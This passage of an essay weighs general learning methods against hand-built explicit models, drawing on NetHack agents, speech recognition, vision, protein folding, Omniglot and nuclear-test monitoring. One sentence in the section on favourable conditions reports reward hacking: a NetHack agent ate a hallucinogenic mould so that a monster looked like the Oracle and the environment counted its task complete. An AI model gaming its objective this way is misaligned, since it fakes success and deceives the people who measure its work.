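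According to *LuckyMera* (2023), an older hand-written program, BotHack, was the first to win NetHack, though mostly by using an exploit that no longer works.

### NetHack since the contest

In 2023 Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on records of AutoAscend's play and combined this with reinforcement learning. The resulting agents outperformed earlier neural agents, but the team found that scaling alone would not close the gap with the best symbolic programs.

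In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 40 billion steps. They chose five rewards: for seeing new parts of the map, going back up a level, getting better armour, eating, and gaining experience. A controller learned how much weight to give each reward at different times. The method learned more slowly than simpler ones at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead. This reverses Sutton's pattern, since the structure people added helped later rather than at first. However, the comparison was with other learned agents, not with AutoAscend.

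Matthews and colleagues also questioned part of the organisers' explanation. Their agent did better than a simpler one even when they set its controller to give most weight to the near future. They concluded that the extra structure had helped the agent explore but had done little for its long-term reasoning.

Unlike the agents of 2021, language models know a great deal of written advice about NetHack, but knowing it is not enough to play well. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. In one condition, a model chose every basic action itself. In another, it chose from 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and ordinary code carried them out. The progress figures below come from the BALROG benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest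 experience level that a player reaches and converts them into the share of human games that were won from that point.

| What the model could choose | Average progress | Average dungeon level | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic actions | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Hand-written skills | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |
| Both | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |

The skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%. Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models by reinforcement learning. The models with hand-written skills improved by about seven times as many dungeon levels as those without, so the skills became more valuable during training. But the amount of training was fixed and fairly small, and models with basic actions might catch up over a longer run. All the agents were still very far from winning.

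Better memory helps too. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models log everything that happened and search the log with code. Their best single game reached 25.7% on the same measure of progress, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. With five attempts at the same dungeon, one agent reached 40.8%. These are best results, so they can't be compared directly with the averages in the table.

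In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models write their own tools and notes between games. Over 40 rounds, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while the other five models improved a little, stayed level or got worse. In an early game, the character died while Opus was trying to pray by typing individual keys. Opus then made a rule to pray only through a program it had written, and in a later game the prayer worked.

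Opus 5.5's mean score of 6,000 is not directly comparable with AutoAscend's median of 5,300. Opus 5.5 always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and had an expert's guide to the game. AutoAscend had to play every character, and about one in twenty of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000. A few very good games can also pull up a mean. Opus 5.5 scored 25,822 in one game in the tenth round, and a game like that adds about 2,600 to the average of ten.

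AI models now write strategies that programmers used to write. AutoAscend's programmers turned their knowledge of the game into code, and Opus 5.5 did something similar using a guide and its own experience. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 wrote a chess program that searches ahead, and corrected it after losing games. If this continues, hand-structured play may lose its lead in NetHack to a general method that writes its own structured programs, much as holders of the third view expect.

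### Conditions that favour general methods

Chess and Go suit general methods unusually well. The rules are known exactly, so a program can predict the position after any move without error. Experience is almost unlimited. A person who played five games of Go a day would need about 2,700 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. Each game has a clear result, which gives the learner a reliable target.

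NetHack shows what can happen when only some of these conditions hold. A computer can generate as many games as its processing power allows, but the score is a poor measure of progress because, as Matthews and colleagues point out, an agent can keep earning points by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another target that failed. An agent had to find a character called the Oracle, and it learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete.

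Even unlimited games can leave gaps in what a program learns. Russell's group found that an average player could beat superhuman Go programs with an unusual style of play. Most of the work Russell has in mind offers fewer advantages than Go. Air traffic control, for example, has no exact simulator of pilots and weather, and a program can't learn by trial and error from millions of real crashes. Puzzle games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 are closer to this situation than Go is, because they hide their rules from the player.

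But games also suit explicit models. The rules of chess contain no approximation error, so the strongest program could keep them while dropping every hand-written method of evaluating positions. This fits the earlier error calculation. Outside games, most of what people can write down is only roughly right.

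## What the record in speech, vision and language shows

Sutton's examples outside games come from speech recognition and computer vision, and he is right that general methods overtook the older designs in both fields. But some of those older designs were explicit probabilistic models that had improved with data for decades, and some built-in structure has survived.

### The speech contest of the 1970s

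From 1971 to 1976 DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid several laboratories to build programs that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Sutton says hidden Markov models won this contest.

The program that met DARPA's targets was Harpy, by Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and it contained a lot of human knowledge. According to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, Harpy compiled every sentence its grammar allowed, with the pronunciations, into one large network, then searched for the path that best matched the sound. To limit the computation, it used beam search, which follows only the most promising partial paths. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted about 5% of sentences incorrectly.

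James and Janet Baker's DRAGON was based on hidden Markov models, and the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* dates it to 1974. Lowerre designed Harpy after comparing DRAGON with Hearsay-I, an earlier system that stored its knowledge as procedures. He kept DRAGON's single network but removed the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, so Harpy wasn't a hidden Markov model in the full sense.

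The other finalists are hard to rank. Hearsay-II, in which separate expert modules exchanged guesses, was nearly as accurate as Harpy but 2 to 20 times slower. Dennis Klatt's *Review of the ARPA Speech Understanding Project* (1977) reports that a system from the company BBN misunderstood 56% of its sentences. But BBN's grammar allowed about 196 possible words at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy, so its task was much harder.

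Sutton therefore credits the statistical systems with winning the contest, although their victory came later. The contest's winner, like Deep Blue, combined hand-written knowledge with an efficient search.

### How hidden Markov models won and then lost

Hidden Markov models took over speech recognition during the 1980s. Such a model treats a word as a chain of hidden states, roughly one for each part of a phoneme (a basic sound of the language). Every hundredth of a second it stays in the same state or moves to the next, and each state makes some sounds more likely than others. A recogniser combines this model of sound with a model of which words tend to follow each other:

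P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

This is Bayes' rule, as in the radar program. Suppose somebody mumbles "safety pin" and the last word sounds more like "bin". With invented numbers, the sound has a probability of 0.06 if the word was "bin" and 0.02 if it was "pin". But after "safety", "pin" has a probability of 0.01 and "bin" only 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0002 for "pin" and 0.000006 for "bin", so the recogniser outputs "pin" with 97% confidence.

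People chose the phonemes, wrote the pronunciation dictionary and decided how the states connected. The computer estimated the probabilities from recordings, and more recordings gave better estimates. In 1985 Robert Mercer of IBM summed this up as "There is no data like more data", according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*. KubeDojo's *The Statistical Underground* reports that Sphinx-II, a later system based on this approach, had the lowest error rate in DARPA's tests of November 1992.

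The models also wrongly assumed that, given the hidden state, each hundredth of a second of sound was independent of the others. If a speaker's cold made each hundredth of a second of a "p" favour "b" by 2 to 1, the model would multiply the odds over ten of them to 1,024 to 1, although all ten reflected the same cold. Engineers reduced the damage by giving the sound less weight, but the assumption remained.

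Neural networks first replaced one part of these systems, the estimate of how well a sound fits a state. Later, end-to-end networks converted sound to text without any hidden Markov model. Word error rates on a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, called Switchboard, show both steps:

| System | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model with older statistics | 309 hours | 23.6% |
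| The same type of model with more data | 2,000 hours | 17.1% |
| Hidden Markov model with a deep network (2011) | 309 hours | 16.1% |
| Combined end-to-end networks (2021) | 300 hours | 5.0% |

The first three results appear in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and the last in *On the Limit of English Conversational Speech Recognition* (2021), by Zoltán Tüske, George Saon and Brian Kingsbury. The deep network did slightly better with 309 hours of training data than the older statistical method did with 2,000. So a more general method may not need more data if the older method's assumptions are bad enough. The 2021 system also benefited from ten more years of other improvements.

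Speech recognition systems kept using hidden Markov models for a surprisingly long time. Microsoft's 2016 system, which matched professional transcribers on Switchboard with an error rate of 5.8%, still contained them. In 2019 Christoph Lüscher and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University trained a system with a hidden Markov model and an end-to-end network on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. The system with the hidden Markov model made 15% fewer errors on clear recordings and 40% fewer on difficult ones. Its lead was larger when they trained both on only 100 hours. A year later Google's end-to-end Conformer network reached error rates of 1.9% and 3.9% on the same tests, compared with 2.3% and 5.0% for the Aachen system. Google used the same 960 hours of speech, so in this case the end-to-end approach moved ahead because of better network design.

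More data helped most with unfamiliar recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes Whisper, a network OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Whisper did about as well on the audiobooks as a network trained specifically on them, but made 55% fewer errors on average on other collections of speech. In 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which connects a speech network to a language model, led a public ranking with an average error rate of 5.63% across several collections.

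Speech recognition is an awkward example for both sides. An explicit probabilistic model improved with data and computation for about forty years, which contradicts any claim that such models can't scale. But end-to-end networks eventually outperformed it, and the effort of hand labelling can't fully explain why, because the networks learned from the same transcripts. The main difference was the explicit model's assumptions about states and independence.

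### From hand-designed features to ImageNet

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs used features that people had designed. A popular one was SIFT, which Sutton mentions. It picks out distinctive points in a picture and describes each with 128 numbers, which record how brightness changes in eight directions in each cell of a four-by-four grid around the point. Only the last stage, which used these descriptions to tell objects apart, was learned.

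ImageNet was a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reached 15.3%. The best entry with hand-designed features had 26.2%, so that approach had stopped improving. By 2015 a much deeper convolutional network had reduced the error rate to 3.6%.

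Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games. Its first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, much like the detectors earlier researchers had programmed by hand. Those researchers were right that edges matter, but they made the mistake of fixing the description of the image in advance, so later stages could not change it.

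### A measured crossover in vision

AlexNet still had convolution built in. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Alexey Dosovitskiy, Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google, tested whether convolution was necessary. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has to learn from data most of what convolution builds in.

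"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with convolutional networks, training both on random samples from a collection of 300 million photographs. With 9 million photographs, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed. With 90 million or more it did better, and a larger pair of networks showed the same pattern. The crossover therefore lay between 9 and 90 million photographs. The earlier error calculation would suggest such a crossover when an assumption is helpful but not exactly true.

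Its position depended heavily on the training method. Dosovitskiy's base-sized transformer classified 77.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly after training on ImageNet alone. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook raised this to 83.1% for the same type of network, without additional photographs. They cropped, distorted and blended the training pictures. This technique, called data augmentation, shows a network changes that shouldn't affect the answer. People choose those changes, so the training data supplied human knowledge that had been removed from the network's design, as Brooks would expect.

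Convolution also performed better at scale than the 2020 experiment suggested. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion photographs. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, comparable to vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. Vision transformers showed that convolution is unnecessary with enough data, but the 2023 result gives little reason to think that it hurts performance.

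### Whether built-in symmetry still helps at scale

Built-in structure has the best chance of staying useful in physical problems, because their symmetries hold exactly. A network is *equivariant* if rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how solid objects move and collide, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. With few training examples, the ordinary network could catch up if it saw rotated copies of the same examples thousands of times. With plentiful data, this augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

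Brehmer and colleagues fitted a formula to each network, where C is the number of operations:

- error of the ordinary transformer = 1.03 ÷ C^0.268
- error of the equivariant transformer = 0.14 ÷ C^0.236

Taken literally, these lines meet at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the budget the paper gives for the largest language models of the time. But the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error, so the lines might never meet. The comparison also counts theoretical operations, and equivariant networks often use hardware less efficiently.

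Both networks had objects built in. They computed one movement for each rigid object and applied it to the whole object, which greatly improved the predictions in early trials. So building in objects, which Sutton would leave out, helped even the network meant to represent the general approach.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of symmetry can grow with scale. This is the study of forces between atoms mentioned earlier. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. The error fell as a power of the computation used, and the power differed between networks:

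| Network | Geometry built in | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Directions in space | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

A hundred times the computation would reduce the basic network's error to 52% of its original value and eSEN's to 16%, the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. Rewarding the basic network for respecting rotations didn't improve its scaling exponent. However, the networks differed in more than symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested only networks that fit on a single graphics processor, and left out ordinary transformers, which had been unstable in training.

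A stronger general network has since caught up with eSEN. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer-based network with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotation symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, it scored 0.924 and eSEN scored 0.925, where 1 is perfect. On a set of small molecules, a smaller version predicted energies more accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and forces in five. It needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two networks took about the same amount in total to train.

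They also explain why some symmetries are easier to learn than others. They estimate how many transformed copies of an example a network would need, if the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

- Mirror images need only two copies.
- Rotations need about 20,000. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere, whose surface contains 4π × 4² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 20,000 patches of that size.
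- Relabelling 30 identical neighbours would need 30! copies, or about 3 × 10³², one for each order in which the program could list them.

A large dataset can cover rotations because similar groups of atoms appear in it at many angles. No dataset could cover every ordering of the atoms, so Bigi and colleagues still build in the rule that order doesn't matter. They also build in the rule that moving the whole material changes nothing, and their final model conserves energy by design.

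Learned symmetry is only approximate. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested many of these potentials for exact rotation symmetry. Those with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98, most of them 1.000, while those that had to learn it scored near zero. The resulting errors are usually small, however. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites two studies in which they were negligible compared with the models' other errors.

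But small asymmetries can change a result completely. In one arrangement of titanium atoms, the forces cancel because of symmetry, although the arrangement is unstable. An equivariant network leaves the atoms where they are. The network trained by Bigi and colleagues pushed them slightly out of position, and they settled into a different structure. Users can prevent this by imposing the symmetry on the network's output, but they still need to know the symmetry to do so.

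So a large general network can match the average accuracy of a network with exact built-in symmetry, at least for rotations. None of these studies shows that building in a correct symmetry makes a network less accurate, though it can make it slower. Building it in still makes sense when guaranteeing the symmetry matters more than speed.

### From grammars to language models

Early translation programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to treat translation like speech recognition. To translate from French to English, their program looked for the English sentence that was both probable as English and likely to have produced the French one. The hidden variables included which English word each French word came from. The researchers estimated the probabilities from the records of the Canadian Parliament, which had to publish them in both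 languages.

Parliament's translated records help explain why people who wrote grammars and meaning representations couldn't compete. Parliament had paid the translators for its own reasons, so IBM got its training data almost free, but nobody produces grammatical diagrams as part of ordinary work. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* points out that the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, took years to make and covered only syntax. It says the Abstract Meaning Representation project, which marked meaning as well, ran into the same problem.

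The third release of that project's collection had about 59,000 sentences. If annotating a sentence takes ten minutes, that is nearly 10,000 hours. Developers train recent language models on roughly ten trillion words, or 500 billion sentences of twenty words each. At the same speed, annotating those would take about 42 million people a year of full-time work. A language model needs no annotation for its basic training, because the next word in the text is the correct answer to each prediction.

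Annotation can't be the whole explanation, however. Statistical translation didn't depend on it, and lost anyway. By the 2000s the standard systems translated short phrases and then arranged them. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared such a system with a neural network in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), translating from English to Spanish. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations:

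| Words of training text | Phrase-based system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural network was useless when trained on the least data, but it was better than the phrase-based system once both had 24 million words. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang later showed that careful tuning greatly reduces the amount of text the neural network needs to overtake the phrase-based system, much as Touvron's training method reduced the data that vision transformers needed. Both systems learned from the same translated sentences, so the phrase-based system lost because of its form. It combined small pieces with little regard for the rest of the sentence.

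This history weakens the argument that language models can make explicit models competitive by annotating their data. Cheap annotation would have helped grammars, but phrase-based translation and hidden Markov models already had cheap data and still fell behind because their assumptions were too crude.

Some of the knowledge that researchers used to specify by hand reappears inside trained networks. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found that they could reconstruct much of a sentence's grammatical tree from the internal numbers of BERT, a language network that nobody had taught grammar. Like AlexNet's edges, the grammar that linguists had described was something real. But finding it in BERT took a separate experiment, and people can't edit it there as they could edit a hand-written rule.

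### Language models in late 2026

General models have since progressed from translation to very difficult mathematics. The best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, when it opened in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43 between the two results, but that can explain only a small part of the rise.

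The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a similar jump on puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. The best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September, Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. It reached 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which suggests that even the strongest general models still depend heavily on the ordinary code around them.

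In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Although general language systems are no longer built on formal logic, it is still the best way to check a proof that few people can follow. The Lean proofs give assurance only about the model's output, whereas Russell wants this sort of assurance for the whole system.

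### Protein structure after AlphaFold 2

Protein folding is a useful test of the lesson because the main results came after Sutton's essay. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a large advance in 2020 with a network that had many specialised parts.

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. It also keeps a table of every pair of positions and updates each pair using the other two pairs in a triangle, because the three distances limit one another. If A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. People knew this geometry and designed the network around it.

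Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked in *SimpleFold* whether such parts are necessary. Their network uses standard transformer blocks and learns rotation symmetry from randomly rotated examples. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a shape. The table gives average scores for similarity to the true shape, where 1 is a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder test.

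| Model | Specialised folding network | Compares related proteins | CASP14 | CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| ESMFold | Yes | No | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.720 | 0.837 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.611 | 0.803 |

AlphaFold 2 is clearly ahead on the harder test, but it receives more information. ESMFold is a fairer comparison for SimpleFold's architecture because both models replace the search for related proteins with a language model trained on protein sequences, but ESMFold keeps specialised parts. SimpleFold did slightly better than ESMFold on CASP14 and slightly worse on CAMEO22. This suggests that much of AlphaFold 2's lead comes from the evolutionary data rather than its geometry.

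SimpleFold also improved with size, though slowly. Its CASP14 score rose from 0.674 at 360 million parameters to 0.720 at 3 billion, or about 0.05 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, it would need roughly 300 times as many parameters to match AlphaFold 2, but this estimate is crude, especially as the largest version also had more training data.

The source of those data is a bigger problem for Sutton's side. Laboratories had determined only about 160,000 of the structures Wang and colleagues used. Nearly 9 million others were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. SimpleFold therefore learned largely from the output of specialised networks, as the searchless chess network learned from Stockfish. Its success shows that a plain network can learn what specialised networks have already learned, but not that it could have learned the same from the experimental structures alone.

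DeepMind's designers, who had the most experience with protein structure prediction, removed only some of the built-in geometry in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. They dropped the equivariant part of the network and relied on data augmentation instead, but kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates.

### Which structure survived

Developers in all these fields dropped descriptions of the content more readily than rules about how the data fit together:

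| Field | What leading general systems dropped | What they usually kept |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Phonemes, pronunciation dictionaries | Conversion of sound into frequencies |
| Vision | SIFT and other hand-designed features | Local patches or convolution |
| Language | Grammar rules, word-by-word links | Division of text into pieces, word order |
| Forces between atoms | Rotation symmetry, in some networks | Irrelevance of labels and absolute position |
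| Proteins | Triangle updates, in SimpleFold | Grouping of atoms into amino acids |

The estimate of how many copies a symmetry requires helps to explain this pattern. Structure tends to survive if it is true, takes little compute and is very hard to learn from examples. Rotation symmetry is true but learnable, so developers can either build it in or let the model learn it. Phonemes fail because they describe real speech only roughly.

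This is worse for Russell than a count of wins and losses suggests. The structure that disappeared from speech and language was phonemes, words and grammatical relations, which people can name and check. Most of what remained makes a network's output insensitive to certain differences in its input, and knowing that the order of atoms doesn't affect a prediction doesn't explain why the network predicts a particular force. The exceptions are solid objects and amino acids, where the divisions people recognise are also real divisions in the data. Aircraft probably belong with those, but much of what Russell would want a general-purpose system to represent, such as what people intend or prefer, is probably more like phonemes.

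## Whether explicit models keep their lead when data are scarce

Speech, photographs and text exist in enormous quantities, which suits general methods. People who expect Russell's approach to lose overall often still grant it a place in narrow technical jobs where data are scarce. The earlier error calculation gives that view some support, since the hand-structured design did better with fewer than about 12,700 training examples. But Russell told Schmidt Sciences that he hopes to redirect effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the large companies, and a handful of specialised tools wouldn't achieve that. Still, if explicit models can't succeed even where data are scarce, the case for them is much weaker.

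Whether data are scarce depends partly on what one counts as data. A child who meets a new letter has one example of it but has already seen thousands of other letters. People who build learning systems can also use related data, and most of the progress general methods have made on small-data problems has come from finding or creating such data.

### Recognising a character after one example

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In its best-known test, the learner gets one drawing of an unfamiliar character. It then has to find the same character among 20 drawings by another person, all from one alphabet, so a random guess is wrong 95% of the time.

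Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a small probabilistic program for drawing it. The program chooses a number of strokes, builds each stroke from short pen movements, and decides where each stroke starts, for example at the end of the previous one. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how BPL searches for a program that could have produced a given picture, then runs that program to draw new examples, and how it compares two pictures by working out how probable one is under the programs that explain the other. Lake and his colleagues supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes, and BPL learned from recordings of people drawing other alphabets which movements and arrangements are common.

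*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the results four years later. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) added a stronger network, which compares two pictures part by part. The table gives error rates after training on 30 other alphabets and on only five, with no artificial additions to the training data.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
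|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network (2021) | 2.5% | 21.0% |

The people answered quickly and weren't rewarded for accuracy, so they could probably have done better. The test has only 400 trials, so the 2021 network's lead over BPL was three errors (ten against thirteen). When trained on five alphabets, which is closer to the number most people have learned to write, BPL made a fifth as many errors as the network.

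Researchers reported much lower error rates for many networks before 2021, but Lake and colleagues found that these researchers had made the test easier. Some asked the network to tell apart characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. The prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0% on that version. Researchers also rotated each practice character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the results as new characters, so 964 characters became 3,856.

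Adding rotated characters to the five alphabets nearly closed the gap. It cut the error rate of Polis and Ilin's network from 21.0% to 4.9%, close to BPL's 4.2%. They also report a perfect score with 30 alphabets, but there the program used the fact that all 20 test drawings showed different characters. Once it had matched nineteen, it could get the last by elimination, whereas BPL classified every drawing separately. Rotating pictures also uses human knowledge, since people know that a letter on its side still looks like a possible letter, but that knowledge is much weaker than a theory of pen strokes and much easier to supply.

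BPL has kept more of its lead in drawing. When it drew new examples of a character, judges asked to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When it invented new characters in the style of an alphabet, they were right 49% of the time. Lake and his colleagues set five tasks for a single model, and by 2019 no other system had attempted them all. In *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), Victor Boutin and colleagues found that image-generating networks had started to close the gap with people at drawing from one example, though their drawings were still less original and recognisable.

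*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) presents a model that, unlike BPL, gets no practice alphabets. It represents each character as a set of bell-shaped distributions over the picture. The paper calls the model's classification "good (albeit not excellent)" and reports that its drawings were convincing. So if a person chooses a suitable form of description, some of the background experience that BPL needed may be unnecessary.

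None of these successes extends far beyond handwriting, because knowledge of pen strokes doesn't help with photographs or speech. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which a language designed for one domain makes learning there more efficient but can express less elsewhere. Omniglot therefore supports the claim that explicit models do well on narrow problems with little data. It also shows that a network may need only a little more data to catch up.

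### Monitoring nuclear tests

The most important working example of Russell's approach is NET-VISA, which he developed with Nimar Arora and Erik Sudderth for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air. Other software first picks out possible wave arrivals in each station's recordings. NET-VISA then groups the arrivals that came from the same event and estimates where and when it happened.

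Earthquakes are plentiful, and the analysts confirm more than a hundred events on an average day. But there have been only six nuclear tests since 1998, all by North Korea, so nobody could train a network on thousands of real tests.

The problem resembles the radar example on a global scale, and the model has the same form:

1. Events occur at random places, depths and times, with random magnitudes. They are most probable where earthquakes have happened before, but possible everywhere.
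2. Each event sends out several kinds of wave. Standard tables of travel times predict when each wave reaches each station, and the actual arrival differs by a random error.
3. A station detects a wave with a probability that depends on the event's magnitude and distance.
4. Stations also report noise, and the trailing vibrations that follow a real wave.

NET-VISA searches for the set of events that best explains all the reports. It proposes a new event, adjusts its position, reassigns arrivals between events, and deletes events that explain too little.

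Stations that report nothing also provide evidence about whether an event happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four stations are close enough to detect a possible event. If the event happened, each has an 80% chance of reporting a wave at the predicted moment. If it didn't, noise produces such a report 1% of the time. Each report multiplies the odds that the event was real by 80, and each silence multiplies them by about 0.2. If the odds beforehand were 10,000 to 1 against, three reports and one silence change them to about 10 to 1 in favour, while two reports and two silences leave them at about 38 to 1 against. Conventional methods discard part of this evidence because they locate an event using only the stations that detected it.

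The older program, Global Association, searched a grid of points covering the Earth and relied on many hand-tuned settings. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), from Russell's group, reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events. The organisation found something similar in regular use. Between July 2018 and July 2019, Global Association's automatic list included about 70% of the events in the bulletin that analysts finally approved, and NET-VISA's included 86%, so the share of missed events fell from about 30% to 14%, a bit more than half. About half of each program's proposed events never made it into the bulletin, so NET-VISA detected more real events without proposing a larger share of false ones.

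NET-VISA expects earthquakes where they have happened before, but this prior has little influence when several stations agree, which reduces the risk that the model will overlook a bomb somewhere else. On the program's logarithmic scale, the evidence for North Korea's 2013 test gave it a score of 821.5, and its location contributed only −12.7. NET-VISA performs slightly worse on earthquakes deeper than 300 kilometres, apparently because it treats all depths as equally likely. This assumption is misspecified, but people were able to find it and can change it.

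Adoption took a long time. The project began in 2009, NET-VISA started producing a parallel list of events in 2017, and all analysts have used it as a supplement since January 2018. CTBTO (2026) reports that in 2025 a technical working group of the treaty's signatories approved NET-VISA's list to replace the older algorithm's list as the starting point for the analysts' work.

### Neural networks in seismology

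Deep learning has become standard for detecting waves in signals from individual stations. In *International Monitoring System 3-component seismic signal detection*, Heck, Garcia and Tibi (2023) tested a network called PhaseNet on data from the treaty's stations. They trained it on 14 years of signals that analysts had linked to events, and compared it with eight versions that other groups had trained on other data. Their versions found about as many real signals as the others but produced a tenth as many false ones. Adding more noise to the training data raised the share of reported signals that were real from 15% to 40%, but lowered the share of real signals that the network found from 60% to 50%.

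*Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations* (Steinberg, 2025) describes new detectors that a German federal institute has also trained for the treaty's network. Even Bayesian Logic, the company of NET-VISA's co-author Arora, is studying such detectors. Rehem (2025), a researcher there, notes in *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection* that neural networks trained only on nearby earthquakes often fail on distant ones, which matter most to a sparse global monitoring network.

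These networks do the step before NET-VISA, so they don't compete with it, and a better detector would give it better data. Russell's group had hoped to use an explicit model for this step too. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes a system that models the vibrations themselves, which recovered three times as many events as earlier methods in a test in the western United States. But the system has remained a research project, while PhaseNet and similar networks have come into wide use.

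Some neural networks do attempt NET-VISA's task. McBrearty and Beroza (2022), in *Earthquake Phase Association with Graph Neural Networks*, built one that treats stations and possible earthquake locations as connected points. In northern California it found about 96% of the known earthquakes above magnitude 1. Wang (2025), in *Research on Multi-Station Phase Picking, Association and Location*, proposes a network that would combine detection with this task, at the Beijing centre that works with the treaty's data. However, McBrearty and Beroza (2026), in *Optimized Source and Station Graphs for Spatially Adaptive Earthquake Phase Association*, say that most recent algorithms still need a lot of tuning for each new setting and struggle over large regions, whereas NET-VISA has to cover the whole planet.

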